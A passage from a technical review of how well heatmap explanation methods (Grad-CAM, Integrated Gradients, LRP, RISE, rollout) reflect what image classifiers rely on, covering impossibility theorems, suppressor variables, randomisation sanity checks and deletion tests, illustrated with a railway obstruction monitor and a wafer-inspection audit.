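However, the label "transformer" is too broad to guide the choice of explanation method. Jia and colleagues trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers: two convolutional networks, a standard vision transformer (ViT) and a Swin transformer. Swin computes attention only within small windows and keeps its results in a spatial grid that shrinks from stage to stage. It has no class token, so it lacks the row of attention weights that rollout uses, but Grad-CAM can use the last grid as it would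 in a convolutional network. In one example from the standard ViT, Grad-CAM produced a blank heatmap.

| Network | Explanation that fits its structure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Grad-CAM or HiResCAM | Coarse grid; Grad-CAM's averaging can erase opposing effects |
| Swin and other transformers with a spatial grid | Grad-CAM on the last stage | The final grid may be only a few cells wide |
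| Standard ViT with a class token | Attention rollout, or relevance propagation for a class-specific map | Rollout is the same for every class |
| Any network, including closed ones | RISE or occlusion | Many runs per image; the result depends on the fill |

A method that suited a network's structure did not always produce the most faithful map. In the wafer tests, rollout on the ViT did better than Grad-CAM on the other three networks, and RISE did better than either. When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, the ViT lost its lead. On photographs of manufactured goods, Grad-CAM beat RISE on the three networks with spatial grids. The comparison on photographs used only one training run per network, so its details may not hold up. Even so, the reversals are reason enough not to assume that a ranking from one inspection task applies to another.

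Computing time also limits the choice of method. Rollout needs one forward pass and Grad-CAM adds one backward pass, so either can accompany every alarm. RISE with 4,000 masks needs 4,000 forward passes for each picture. Jia and colleagues therefore propose it as an offline reference for auditing the quick map that operators see. For camera 7, that audit would have to include captioned pictures of clear track and use a mask fill that removes the lettering.

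## What mathematics shows about attribution

A theorem holds for every network that meets its assumptions, whereas a ranking from one inspection task may not apply to other tasks. A proof could therefore, in principle, establish which heatmaps to trust before any testing. Most proofs so far are negative results, showing that whole families of attribution methods cannot be used to answer certain questions.

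### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat an attribution as a diagnostic test. An engineer wants to know whether a model's score reacts when one feature *x<sub>j</sub>* of an image changes by at most δ. The engineer applies a rule to the attributions alone to decide whether to flag the model as reacting. Sensitivity here is the lowest probability of a flag over all models that do react, and specificity is the lowest probability of no flag over all models that don't. Both are therefore worst-case guarantees rather than averages.

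The theorem covers methods with two properties. Completeness, familiar from Integrated Gradients, extends to several baseline images by using their average score:

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> φ<sub>*j*</sub> = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)],

where φ<sub>*j*</sub> is the attribution of feature *j* and *X* is a random baseline image. Linearity concerns models that simply add up a separate function of each feature, *f*(*x*) = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f<sub>p</sub>*(*x<sub>p</sub>*). In such a model, each feature must get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so do Shapley values in their most common form, which fills in absent features from the baseline. For an additive model, the two properties together leave only one possible attribution:

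φ<sub>*j*</sub> = *f<sub>j</sub>*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) − E[*f<sub>j</sub>*(*X<sub>j</sub>*)].

The result also assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the range *x<sub>j</sub>* ± δ, as a black image does for any pixel that isn't nearly black. It further assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, so large enough ones meet this second condition.

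Under these assumptions, every rule for reading the attributions satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and flagging every model gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No complete and linear method can guarantee better results than these. In terms of the caption example, the guaranteed likelihood ratio of a flag is never above 1.

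The proof is by construction. For any behaviour near *x<sub>j</sub>* and any number φ, one can build a model with that behaviour and an attribution of φ by adjusting the function outside the range. So a model that is flat near *x<sub>j</sub>* and one that reacts there can both have an attribution of 0. The engineer's rule receives the same input for both, so it flags both with the same probability *p*. Its sensitivity is then at most *p* and its specificity at most 1 − *p*.

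The theorem limits what a user can infer from a method that satisfies both requirements. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements. Switching to another method that satisfies them is unlikely to help, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a formal argument that methods obeying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

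### The idea in one dimension

Suppose the only feature is the brightness *b* of the caption, from 0 (no caption) to 1. The baseline is 0 and the image has *b* = 0.8. Completeness requires the attribution to equal *f*(0.8) − *f*(0), regardless of how the score *f* behaves between 0 and 0.8 or just above 0.8.

| Model | Score as the caption gets brighter | Near *b* = 0.8 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
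| A | Rises from 0 to 1 by *b* = 0.5, then stays at 1 | Flat | 1 |
| B | Falls from 0.5 to 0 by *b* = 0.7, then climbs to 1 by *b* = 0.9 | Steep | 0 |
| C | Stays at 0.5 | Flat | 0 |

Making the caption slightly fainter does not change the output of model A, although A has the largest attribution. The same change can move model B's output from an uncertain score to no alarm, although B has the same attribution as model C, which ignores the caption.

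Model A behaves as the small classifier in the previous section did on clear track with a caption. Integrated Gradients gave the caption an attribution of 1 there, which correctly measured how much the caption contributed to the score compared with having no caption. That attribution is wrong only if the engineer takes it to mean that fading the caption a little would lower the score. Much of the theorem's force comes from this difference between what the method measures and what the user wants to know. Model B is more troubling because an attribution of 0 seems to indicate no problem under either reading.

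### Worst cases and trained networks

A worst-case theorem can overstate the problem, since training may never produce the models used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analysed averages over a simple family of models. One member of that family is *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. At *x* = 1, with baseline values that have mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the attribution is 0.25*a* − 1 and the true slope is 2*a* − 1. These have opposite signs when *a* is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

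They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For 20 test examples per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. These changes showed whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature and whether raising the feature would raise the output. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values predicted these results little better than guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but all five methods were close to guessing on the images.

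For camera 7, the image results are weak evidence on whether a heatmap can pick out a caption, because the experiments tested single pixels. Each feature was one pixel, and the test covered a sample of ten pixels per image. Brightening one pixel by a tenth seldom has much effect on a classifier's output, and nobody at the railway needs to know which pixels matter slightly more than others. A caption covers hundreds of pixels that appear and disappear together. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments did not test groups.

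### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply to the gradient when changes are very small. The gradient is the rate of change at *x*, so for a small enough δ it separates models that react from models that don't with a sensitivity and specificity of 1. But how small δ must be depends on the model, and the railway wants to know what happens when the caption disappears completely. On clear track with a caption, the small classifier's gradient is 0, which correctly describes the effect of fading the caption slightly but doesn't show what removing it would do.

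Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it with the feature at randomly chosen settings. If the score cannot change faster than some known rate, a reaction at one setting extends to nearby settings too. Each random setting therefore has at least some probability *q* of exposing the reaction, and the probability that *n* of them all miss it is at most (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A model that doesn't react is never flagged. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs, as many as five RISE maps with 4,000 masks each, would detect a 1% change in output with a sensitivity above 90% when the pixels change by 5%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so a blind search over a full-sized caption is infeasible.

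An engineer who already suspects the caption can test it without a blind search by pasting it in or painting it out, which changes all its pixels together and takes one extra run per image. The case for attribution is strongest before anyone has a suspicion, when a heatmap may suggest what to paste or erase. The theorem neither guarantees that such suggestions will be good nor rules out that they often are.

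### Features that help without predicting anything

Even a method that reports a model's dependence correctly can mislead. Suppose a pale rock makes the track bed look brighter, but so does sunlight. Let *z* = 1 for an obstruction and −1 for clear track, and let η be the lighting. A camera measures two things:

*x*<sub>1</sub> = *z* + η (brightness of the track bed), and *x*<sub>2</sub> = η (brightness of a concrete wall beside it).

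The track bed alone is unreliable, because clear track in strong sun (η = 3) has a brightness of 2, while a rock at dusk (η = 0) has a brightness of only 1. The wall carries no information about rocks, but subtracting its brightness from the track bed's removes the effect of the light, since *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> = *z* in any light. The best linear rule therefore gives the wall a weight of −1, equal in size to the track bed's weight of 1. Statisticians call a feature like the wall a suppressor variable, meaning that it is not associated with the label but lets the model remove noise from a feature that is.

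When a rock lies in strong sun, the measurements are (4, 3). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both assign 4 to the track bed and −3 to the wall. A heatmap of absolute values would colour the wall three quarters as strongly as the track bed, where the rock lies.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general version with two partly correlated noise terms. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and counterfactuals all gave the suppressor some importance. Ignoring low-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's. The methods that gave it exactly zero used statistics of the training data as well as the model. One of them, the activation pattern, takes the covariance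 of each feature with the model's output. In the railway example, this covariance is 1 for the track bed and 0 for the wall.

Their analysis covers only a linear model with two features. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) expect lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target to act as suppressors in photographs. Clark and colleagues point out that a translucent watermark could also act as a suppressor when it lies over the animal and the network has to subtract it.

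Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) ran the main image experiment, reported in *XAI-TRIS*. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds of 64 × 64 pixels and trained three types of network to tell the classes apart. The background was independent noise in one version and smoothed noise in another. Smoothing meant that pixels beside a shape carried information about the noise on top of the shape, so they could act as suppressors. Sixteen attribution methods mostly located the shapes less well on the smoothed backgrounds. When the shapes could also move and rotate, a simple edge filter that did not use the model beat nearly all of the methods.

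Two features of the design make the drop hard to interpret. First, the smoothed images also had different signal strengths. With moving shapes, the shape's weight in the image was 0.375 instead of 0.575, so suppressors may account for only part of the drop. Second, the scoring counted every attribution outside the shapes as an error. If a network used the background to cancel noise, a heatmap that faithfully showed this would get a lower score.

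### What a correct attribution should report

That last point has long been disputed. The statements "the model uses this feature" and "this feature predicts the label" can each be true without the other.

| Feature | The model uses it | It predicts the label in the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Caption, in the original example | Yes | Yes |
| Brightness of the wall | Yes | No |
| Rock face behind camera 7's track, in a model that ignores it | No | Yes |

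Haufe and colleagues want an attribution to respect the second statement, so they propose that a method should give a feature importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They argue that people already read heatmaps this way and draw bad conclusions when the condition fails. An engineer who finds the wall highlighted might conclude that the network has learned a shortcut and mask the wall out, which would make its errors in changing light worse. Similarly, a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute may be exploiting that attribute or removing its influence from other features. Haufe and colleagues add that tests which delete features and measure the loss of accuracy share the problem, because deleting a suppressor also makes predictions worse.

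The mathematical results even make it unclear what "using" a feature means here. The score stays the same when a cloud covers the sun and darkens both the track bed and the wall, but it changes when somebody edits only the wall's pixels.

But such an edit can happen in practice, and this is the other side's best argument. On clear track in strong sun, the measurements are (2, 3) and the score is −1. If a passing shadow falls only on the wall and lowers its brightness to 1, the score becomes +1 and the railway gets a false alarm. An attribution that left out the wall because the wall doesn't predict rocks would hide the cause. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also favours the data-based definition, but it acknowledges that most heatmap methods are meant to find features that influence the model's decision. Marking the wall is correct by that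 standard.

The same disagreement appears in the literature on Shapley values, as a question of what to put in place of an absent feature. For the caption-only classifier in the previous section, averaging over values that usually occur together credited the obstruction, but using a fixed baseline did not. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) presents the case for counting such indirect influence, which here is that the obstruction carries information about the caption and therefore about the output. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the value so that users can see the model's own dependence separately from the effect of correlated features. Averaging doesn't satisfy Haufe and colleagues either, since Wilming and colleagues found that it still gives importance to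 suppressors.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application, using credit scoring and biological discovery as examples. Haufe and colleagues also accept that different users need different explanations. For a safety monitor, the question about the model should come first, because what the network responds to determines its alarms and misses. The answer to the question about the data then determines the repair. The caption case requires new training images, while the wall case may require only a second reference point that the same shadow won't cover.

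### Correlated features and retraining

When two features carry nearly the same information, a trained model may rely more on either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of such features cannot be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties all at once. ("Complete" in their title means free of ties, not completeness in the sense used above.) Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on feature *j*, and another produces an equally good model that relies more on feature *k*. A faithful ranking has to put *j* first for one model and *k* first for the other, but a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both, so the ranking can meet both requirements only by tying the two features. The proof has been checked by computer in Lean.

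The importance ranking of interchangeable features can flip in up to half of all retrainings. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Averaging over 25 or more trained models reduced flips to below 1%, but it meant reporting some features as tied.

Most of this evidence comes from tables and decision trees, and it ranks features for a whole model rather than one picture, so it provides little information about whether a given heatmap is right. Two retrained networks can get different heatmaps for the same photograph, and both maps can be faithful. The result does matter for deciding what a validation covers. With equal numbers of obstructed and clear pictures, the correlation between caption and obstruction in the railway's archive is about 0.70. The caption and the obstruction aren't interchangeable, so the theorem doesn't guarantee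 a flip, but one trained network may still rely on the caption more than another. The railway should test the exact weights that it will put into service, because an average over 25 networks wouldn't describe any one of them, and it should repeat the test after every retraining.

### Backpropagation rules that lose the class

The result that applies most directly to images concerns methods that pass relevance backwards through a network using their own rules instead of the gradient. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) studied several variants of LRP and related methods such as Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass.

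Some LRP variants pass on only positive contributions. Suppose each layer has two units. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second sends 40% and 60%. One layer down, the split is 0.70 to 0.30 if all the relevance starts on "obstructed" and 0.40 to 0.60 if it all starts on "clear". After five such layers, the splits are 0.572 to 0.428 and 0.570 to 0.430, so the starting class has almost no effect on the result.

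Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. Rescaling the heatmap then removes the difference in size between these multiples, so the last layers, which determine the predicted class, can hardly change the map.

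The proof concerns the limit of infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also tested two common convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 photographs. They did not test transformers. For the affected methods, the maps for the correct class and a random class were almost identical. A mixed version of LRP, which uses a different rule for the final layers, produced maps that changed with the class on VGG-16, but mainly by brightening or dimming whole regions. The problem remained on ResNet-50. The basic LRP rule, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME do not have this defect.

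They suggest that the defect went unnoticed because standard test photographs usually contain one object, so a map that only outlines it looks convincing. At camera 7, such a map could mark both the rock and the caption without showing which counted towards the alarm. To check for the defect, an engineer can compute the maps for "obstructed" and "clear" and compare them without taking absolute values. In a network with only two categories, a sound method can produce two maps that differ only in sign, and absolute values would make them look identical.

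## Tests that scramble the model or delete parts of the image

No theorem guarantees that a heatmap shows what a trained network relies on, so engineers have to test the explanation software on the network itself. They can start two kinds of test immediately because neither needs a known failure. In the first, they change the network and check whether the heatmap changes too. In the second, they remove the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and check whether the network's score falls.

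### Randomising the weights and the labels

An edge detector is a program that draws a line wherever the brightness of a picture changes sharply. It doesn't use a classifier, yet Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found its output strikingly similar to some heatmaps. At camera 7, an edge detector would always mark the caption, whether or not the classifier relied on it, because lettering has sharp edges. As a test of whether the classifier depends on the caption, it would have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

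"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests to catch explanation methods that produce similar heatmaps whatever the network has learned. In the parameter randomisation test, the software computes a heatmap, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and computes the heatmap again. If the two maps look alike, the method can't be showing what the network learned. The cascading version randomises the last layer first and works back towards the image, computing a new heatmap at each step. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact.

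The main experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and randomised its weights in 17 blocks. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

The data randomisation test shuffles the training labels instead. Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels until the networks' answers matched those labels for more than 95% of the training images. The networks could do this only by memorising, and on new images they did no better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM produced clearly different maps for these networks than for networks trained on the true labels. But Guided Backpropagation still marked most of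 the digit, and a person could easily have mistaken its map for a sensible explanation.

### Deciding whether a heatmap has changed

Integrated Gradients passed or failed depending on how the experimenters compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. The rank correlation of the absolute attributions also stayed high, but the correlation of the signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. For example, if four pixels have attributions of 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomisation and 4, 3, −2 and −1 afterwards, the rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values but 0.2 for the signed values.

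The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a white digit on a black background keeps its shape whatever the gradients are. Two of the method's inventors replied that the method passes the test when the comparison uses signed values, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*.

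Binder and colleagues found a deeper problem with the similarity measures. One common choice, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps *A* and *B* patch by patch. Part of its formula is

(2σ<sub>*AB*</sub> + *C*) / (σ<sub>*A*</sub>² + σ<sub>*B*</sub>² + *C*),

where σ<sub>*AB*</sub> is the covariance of the two patches, σ<sub>*A*</sub>² and σ<sub>*B*</sub>² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole expression. A program that ignored the classifier and drew fresh random dots each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

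The choice of images also matters. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to the digit, so even a good method could produce similar maps for both. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked both objects for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test. The evidence is mainly example pictures, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that the method never depends on the model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, still describes Guided Backpropagation as independent of the model's parameters.

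This result is consistent with the finding by Sixt and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation produces almost the same map for the correct class and a random one. Training changes the lower layers and therefore the map, but the choice of class at the top may still barely affect it. A method can therefore pass the randomisation test and be unable to show why the network classified an image as "obstructed" rather than "clear".

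### The order of randomisation and the revised tests

Binder and colleagues explain why a faithful heatmap may change only a little when randomisation starts at the last layer. Suppose the early layers don't respond to a patch of plain sky. The output then cannot depend on that patch, whatever numbers replace the later layers, so a faithful heatmap leaves it blank before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores.

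Strong signals also tend to stay strong when the network is scrambled. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and one group is five times as active as the other. If the more active group's total contribution is positive, the formula that Binder and colleagues derive gives the less active group only about a 6% chance of contributing more. The regions that excite the early layers will therefore usually dominate the scrambled network's heatmap too.

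These effects help explain why different tests can rank the same methods differently. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each heatmap ranked highest and measured how far the model's score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse than both under randomisation. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether the weights affect a heatmap at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

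The method of drawing the random weights may also affect the results. Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two distributions, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the results depend on the method.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test) averages the heatmaps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. It also randomises from the first layer upwards. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and compares the complexity of the two maps instead of their similarity:

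score = (ξ(*ê*) − ξ(*e*)) / ξ(*e*), with ξ = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>*,

where *e* is the original heatmap, *ê* is the heatmap of the random network, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of pixels whose attribution falls into bin *i* of a histogram. If 90% of the pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, ξ is 0.33. If the random network's map splits evenly between the two bins, ξ rises to 0.69 and the score is about 1.1. A positive score means that the map became less orderly when the network lost what it had learned.

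However, the histogram doesn't record position, so a method could move all its attribution from the rock to the sky and still score 0, as if nothing had changed.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods with four combinations of network and image collection. Every method's heatmaps changed to some degree under randomisation, so all ten methods passed the yes-or-no version of the test. The original test and Efficient MPRT ranked the methods very differently. Efficient MPRT placed Guided Backpropagation above the gradient methods that had ranked above it in the original test. In some settings, random attributions ranked above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, though by small margins. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and Efficient MPRT between 0.55 and 0.74. The improvement is too small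 to justify choosing one heatmap method over another based on these scores.

Researchers have extended the two original tests to other kinds of model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to programs that draw a box around each object, as many track monitors do. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer test to a transformer called HiT. The heatmaps before and after randomisation had little in common, although their similarity was higher on one correlation measure than on the other. Random dots would have produced the same low similarity, so the paper goes too far in taking it as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

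### Deleting pixels in order of importance

Deletion tests leave the network as it is and change the image. The software sorts the pixels by attribution, replaces the highest-ranked ones with a neutral value, runs the classifier, and repeats this until no original pixels remain. If *s*(*q*) is the score after removing the fraction *q* of the pixels, the deletion area is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *s*(*q*) d*q*.

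A small area is good because it means that the score fell early. Suppose two methods each produce a heatmap for the same alarm at camera 7:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Heatmap B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 |

To calculate the area, the software averages each pair of neighbouring scores, multiplies each average by the step width of 0.25, and adds up the results. For heatmap A this is 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.30. By this measure, the pixels that mattered come earlier in A's ranking.

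The insertion test reverses the deletion test by starting with a blank image and adding the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area under the curve is good. Both tests need a random ordering for comparison, because a deletion area of 0.45 means little if deleting pixels at random gives 0.48.

The deletion test works poorly for one of the most dangerous errors, a missed obstruction. When the classifier misses a rock, it outputs "clear", and deleting pixels rarely creates evidence of an obstruction. The score for "clear" can therefore stay high no matter which pixels the heatmap marks. Testing this error would require tracking the score for "obstructed" instead, which was already low.

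### Filling the holes

Software that deletes a pixel has to replace it with something. If it paints a rock black, the network receives a picture of a track with a black patch on it, and no picture in its training set looked like that. The score may fall because the rock is gone or because the network responds unpredictably to strange pictures. It may also stay high because a black patch looks like an obstruction.

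Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 so that the network being tested would already have been trained on images with deleted pixels. The method deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If accuracy drops sharply, the deleted pixels carried information about the label that the remaining ones could not replace. In the original experiments, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

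But retraining can make a correct heatmap score badly. Suppose a heatmap correctly shows that the classifier relies on the caption. ROAR deletes the captions, and the new network learns to recognise rocks, so its accuracy barely falls. The holes can also reveal the label. In the railway's archive, 80% of the obstructed images and 10% of the clear ones have a caption, which deletion replaces with a hole in the corner. With equal numbers of obstructed and clear images, a network that labelled an image "obstructed" only when it had that hole would be right 85% of the time.

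Rong and colleagues responded in 2022 with ROAD (remove and debias), which replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the outline of the deleted area harder to detect. ROAD needs no retraining, so it tests the same network that will go into service. If a caption were deleted, ROAD would fill the corner with the colours of the surrounding ballast. Deleting a large rock would leave a smooth patch, which may still be unlike the images the network was trained on.

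Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used ROAD to check whether changes in training could improve heatmaps. They trained some networks on images altered slightly to provoke errors, and gave others an extra step that smooths the feature maps. The training mostly concentrated the attributions on fewer pixels, smoothing made them more stable, and the ROAD results did not get worse. However, on ImageNette, a small set of photographs, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.3% to 66.6% when both changes were used, so the heatmaps explained a network that made nine times as many errors.

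### The wafer-inspection audit

The effect of the fill is clearest in the 2026 audit by Jia and colleagues. A wafer is a disc of silicon that carries many chips, and a wafer map shows which of them are defective. The audit used 172,950 labelled maps in nine classes. Eight classes are defect patterns such as rings and scratches, and the ninth, with about 85% of the maps, is for maps with no defect pattern. Jia and colleagues kept all wafers from one manufacturing lot in the same part of the data so that near-duplicates would not end up in the test set.

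The researchers trained four kinds of network three times each and computed deletion areas on 594 images per kind, setting pixels to zero in 20 steps. They used attention rollout on the standard ViT, Grad-CAM on the other three, and RISE on all four.

| Network | Balanced accuracy | Paired method | Deletion area, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Paired method, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.90 | Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
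| DenseNet121 | 0.90 | Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.82 | Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.80 | Attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

With zero fill, the ViT had the best result from its paired method, although it was the least accurate classifier. Its area was 0.211, against 0.432–0.525 for the other three, and the order was the same in all three training runs. The order also held when Jia and colleagues used only images that all four networks had classified correctly, so the ViT's errors don't explain its lead. On the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM did about as well as deleting pixels at random (0.486 against 0.498 for ResNet18 and 0.544 against 0.508 for DenseNet121, in one training run of each). The raw ResNet18 maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every class. An inspector who saw only a few maps laid over the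 wafers could easily have missed this, because the wafer pattern showed through the colours.

The difference came largely from the explanation methods. When Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM on the ViT, the deletion area rose to 0.492. It was 0.367 when they used only the attention of the ViT's last layer. With RISE, the area fell to about 0.1 for every network. RISE had an advantage on this test because it builds its maps by setting parts of the image to zero, which is also how the test deletes pixels.

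Replacing deleted pixels with blurred ones changed the order. The two transformers fell from the top two places to the bottom two, and ResNet18 came first. The columns for RISE and blur come from one training run per network, with 198 images each. Neither fill is simply wrong. On a wafer map, zero is the background value, so zero fill removes a chip from the picture altogether. Blurring a compact cluster of defects may leave enough of it visible for the network to recognise, which penalises a heatmap that marks the cluster precisely.

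The audit also shows that deletion tests are weak on images without a target. The paired methods had areas of 0.59–0.87 on wafers with no defect pattern, compared with average areas of 0.16–0.48 on defective wafers.

Jia and colleagues repeated the audit on 5,354 photographs of manufactured goods, this time training each network once to separate good items from defective ones. Grad-CAM had areas of 0.413 on ResNet18, 0.509 on Swin and 0.671 on DenseNet121, while rollout on the ViT had 0.770. RISE, which had clearly done best on wafers, did poorly here, with areas from 0.656 to 0.938. Finer masks didn't fix this, so a method that uses the same operation as the test won't necessarily score well on it.

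### Whether the tests agree with one another

A ranking of explanation methods is useful only if it holds for new images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) borrowed a way of checking this from psychological testing, where researchers ask whether several raters give a patient similar marks. Here each image acts as a rater and ranks the heatmap methods. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, measure the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

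α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>,

where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. If the railway's images disagreed three quarters as much as random rankings would, α would be 0.25, and the average ranking would say little about which method to trust on the next alarm.

Fresz and colleagues also extend a test by Arias-Duart and colleagues, which leaves all the pictures intact, by adding scores that count negative attribution. The test arranges four photographs in a square, two from the target class and two from other classes. Its original score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two correct photographs. A map with 60 of its 80 units there scores 0.75, while one that spread them evenly would score 0.5. This can expose methods that outline every object regardless of class. But the score counts any positive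 attribution inside a correct photograph, even if it falls on the wrong evidence. In a square of railway pictures, a map that highlighted only the caption would get full marks, because the caption lies inside the obstructed picture.

### What a pass establishes

Passing a randomisation test shows that the learned weights affect the heatmap in some way. The test is worth running because a method that fails can't be used to debug a network, unless the failure is due to absolute values, partial randomisation or an unsuitable set of images. Fresz and colleagues also say that a failed check reveals a problem but that passing is not enough to trust a method.

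The comparison is also much easier than the one an inspector needs, because a trained network and a random one differ in almost everything they compute. The inspector has to distinguish between two well-trained track monitors, one of which uses the caption, and they may agree on nearly every picture in the archive. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, a difference of this kind left only a weak trace in the heatmaps. A method that responds strongly to random weights could still miss such a difference.

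Passing a deletion test shows that replacing the marked pixels with a particular fill lowers the score for a particular image. A heatmap can pass without revealing the classifier's fault. For example, the small classifier raises an alarm for either a rock or a caption. A heatmap that marks the rock at camera 12 gets the best possible deletion result, but it doesn't show that the classifier also depends on the caption.

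In a picture with both the rock and the caption, the score stays at 1 after the first deletion and drops to 0 after the second. If the two cover equal areas, the curve is the same whichever one the heatmap ranks first. The engineer can't use a deletion test to determine which order is right, because neither order is right for this image.

Even on a false alarm over clear track, a good deletion result identifies the region that matters but not the feature within it, because blanking the corner removes everything there. To test the lettering alone, the engineer has to erase only the letters and keep the rest of the corner. To test whether a heatmap method can distinguish a classifier that uses the letters from one that doesn't, someone has to train both.

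## Experiments with failures planted on purpose

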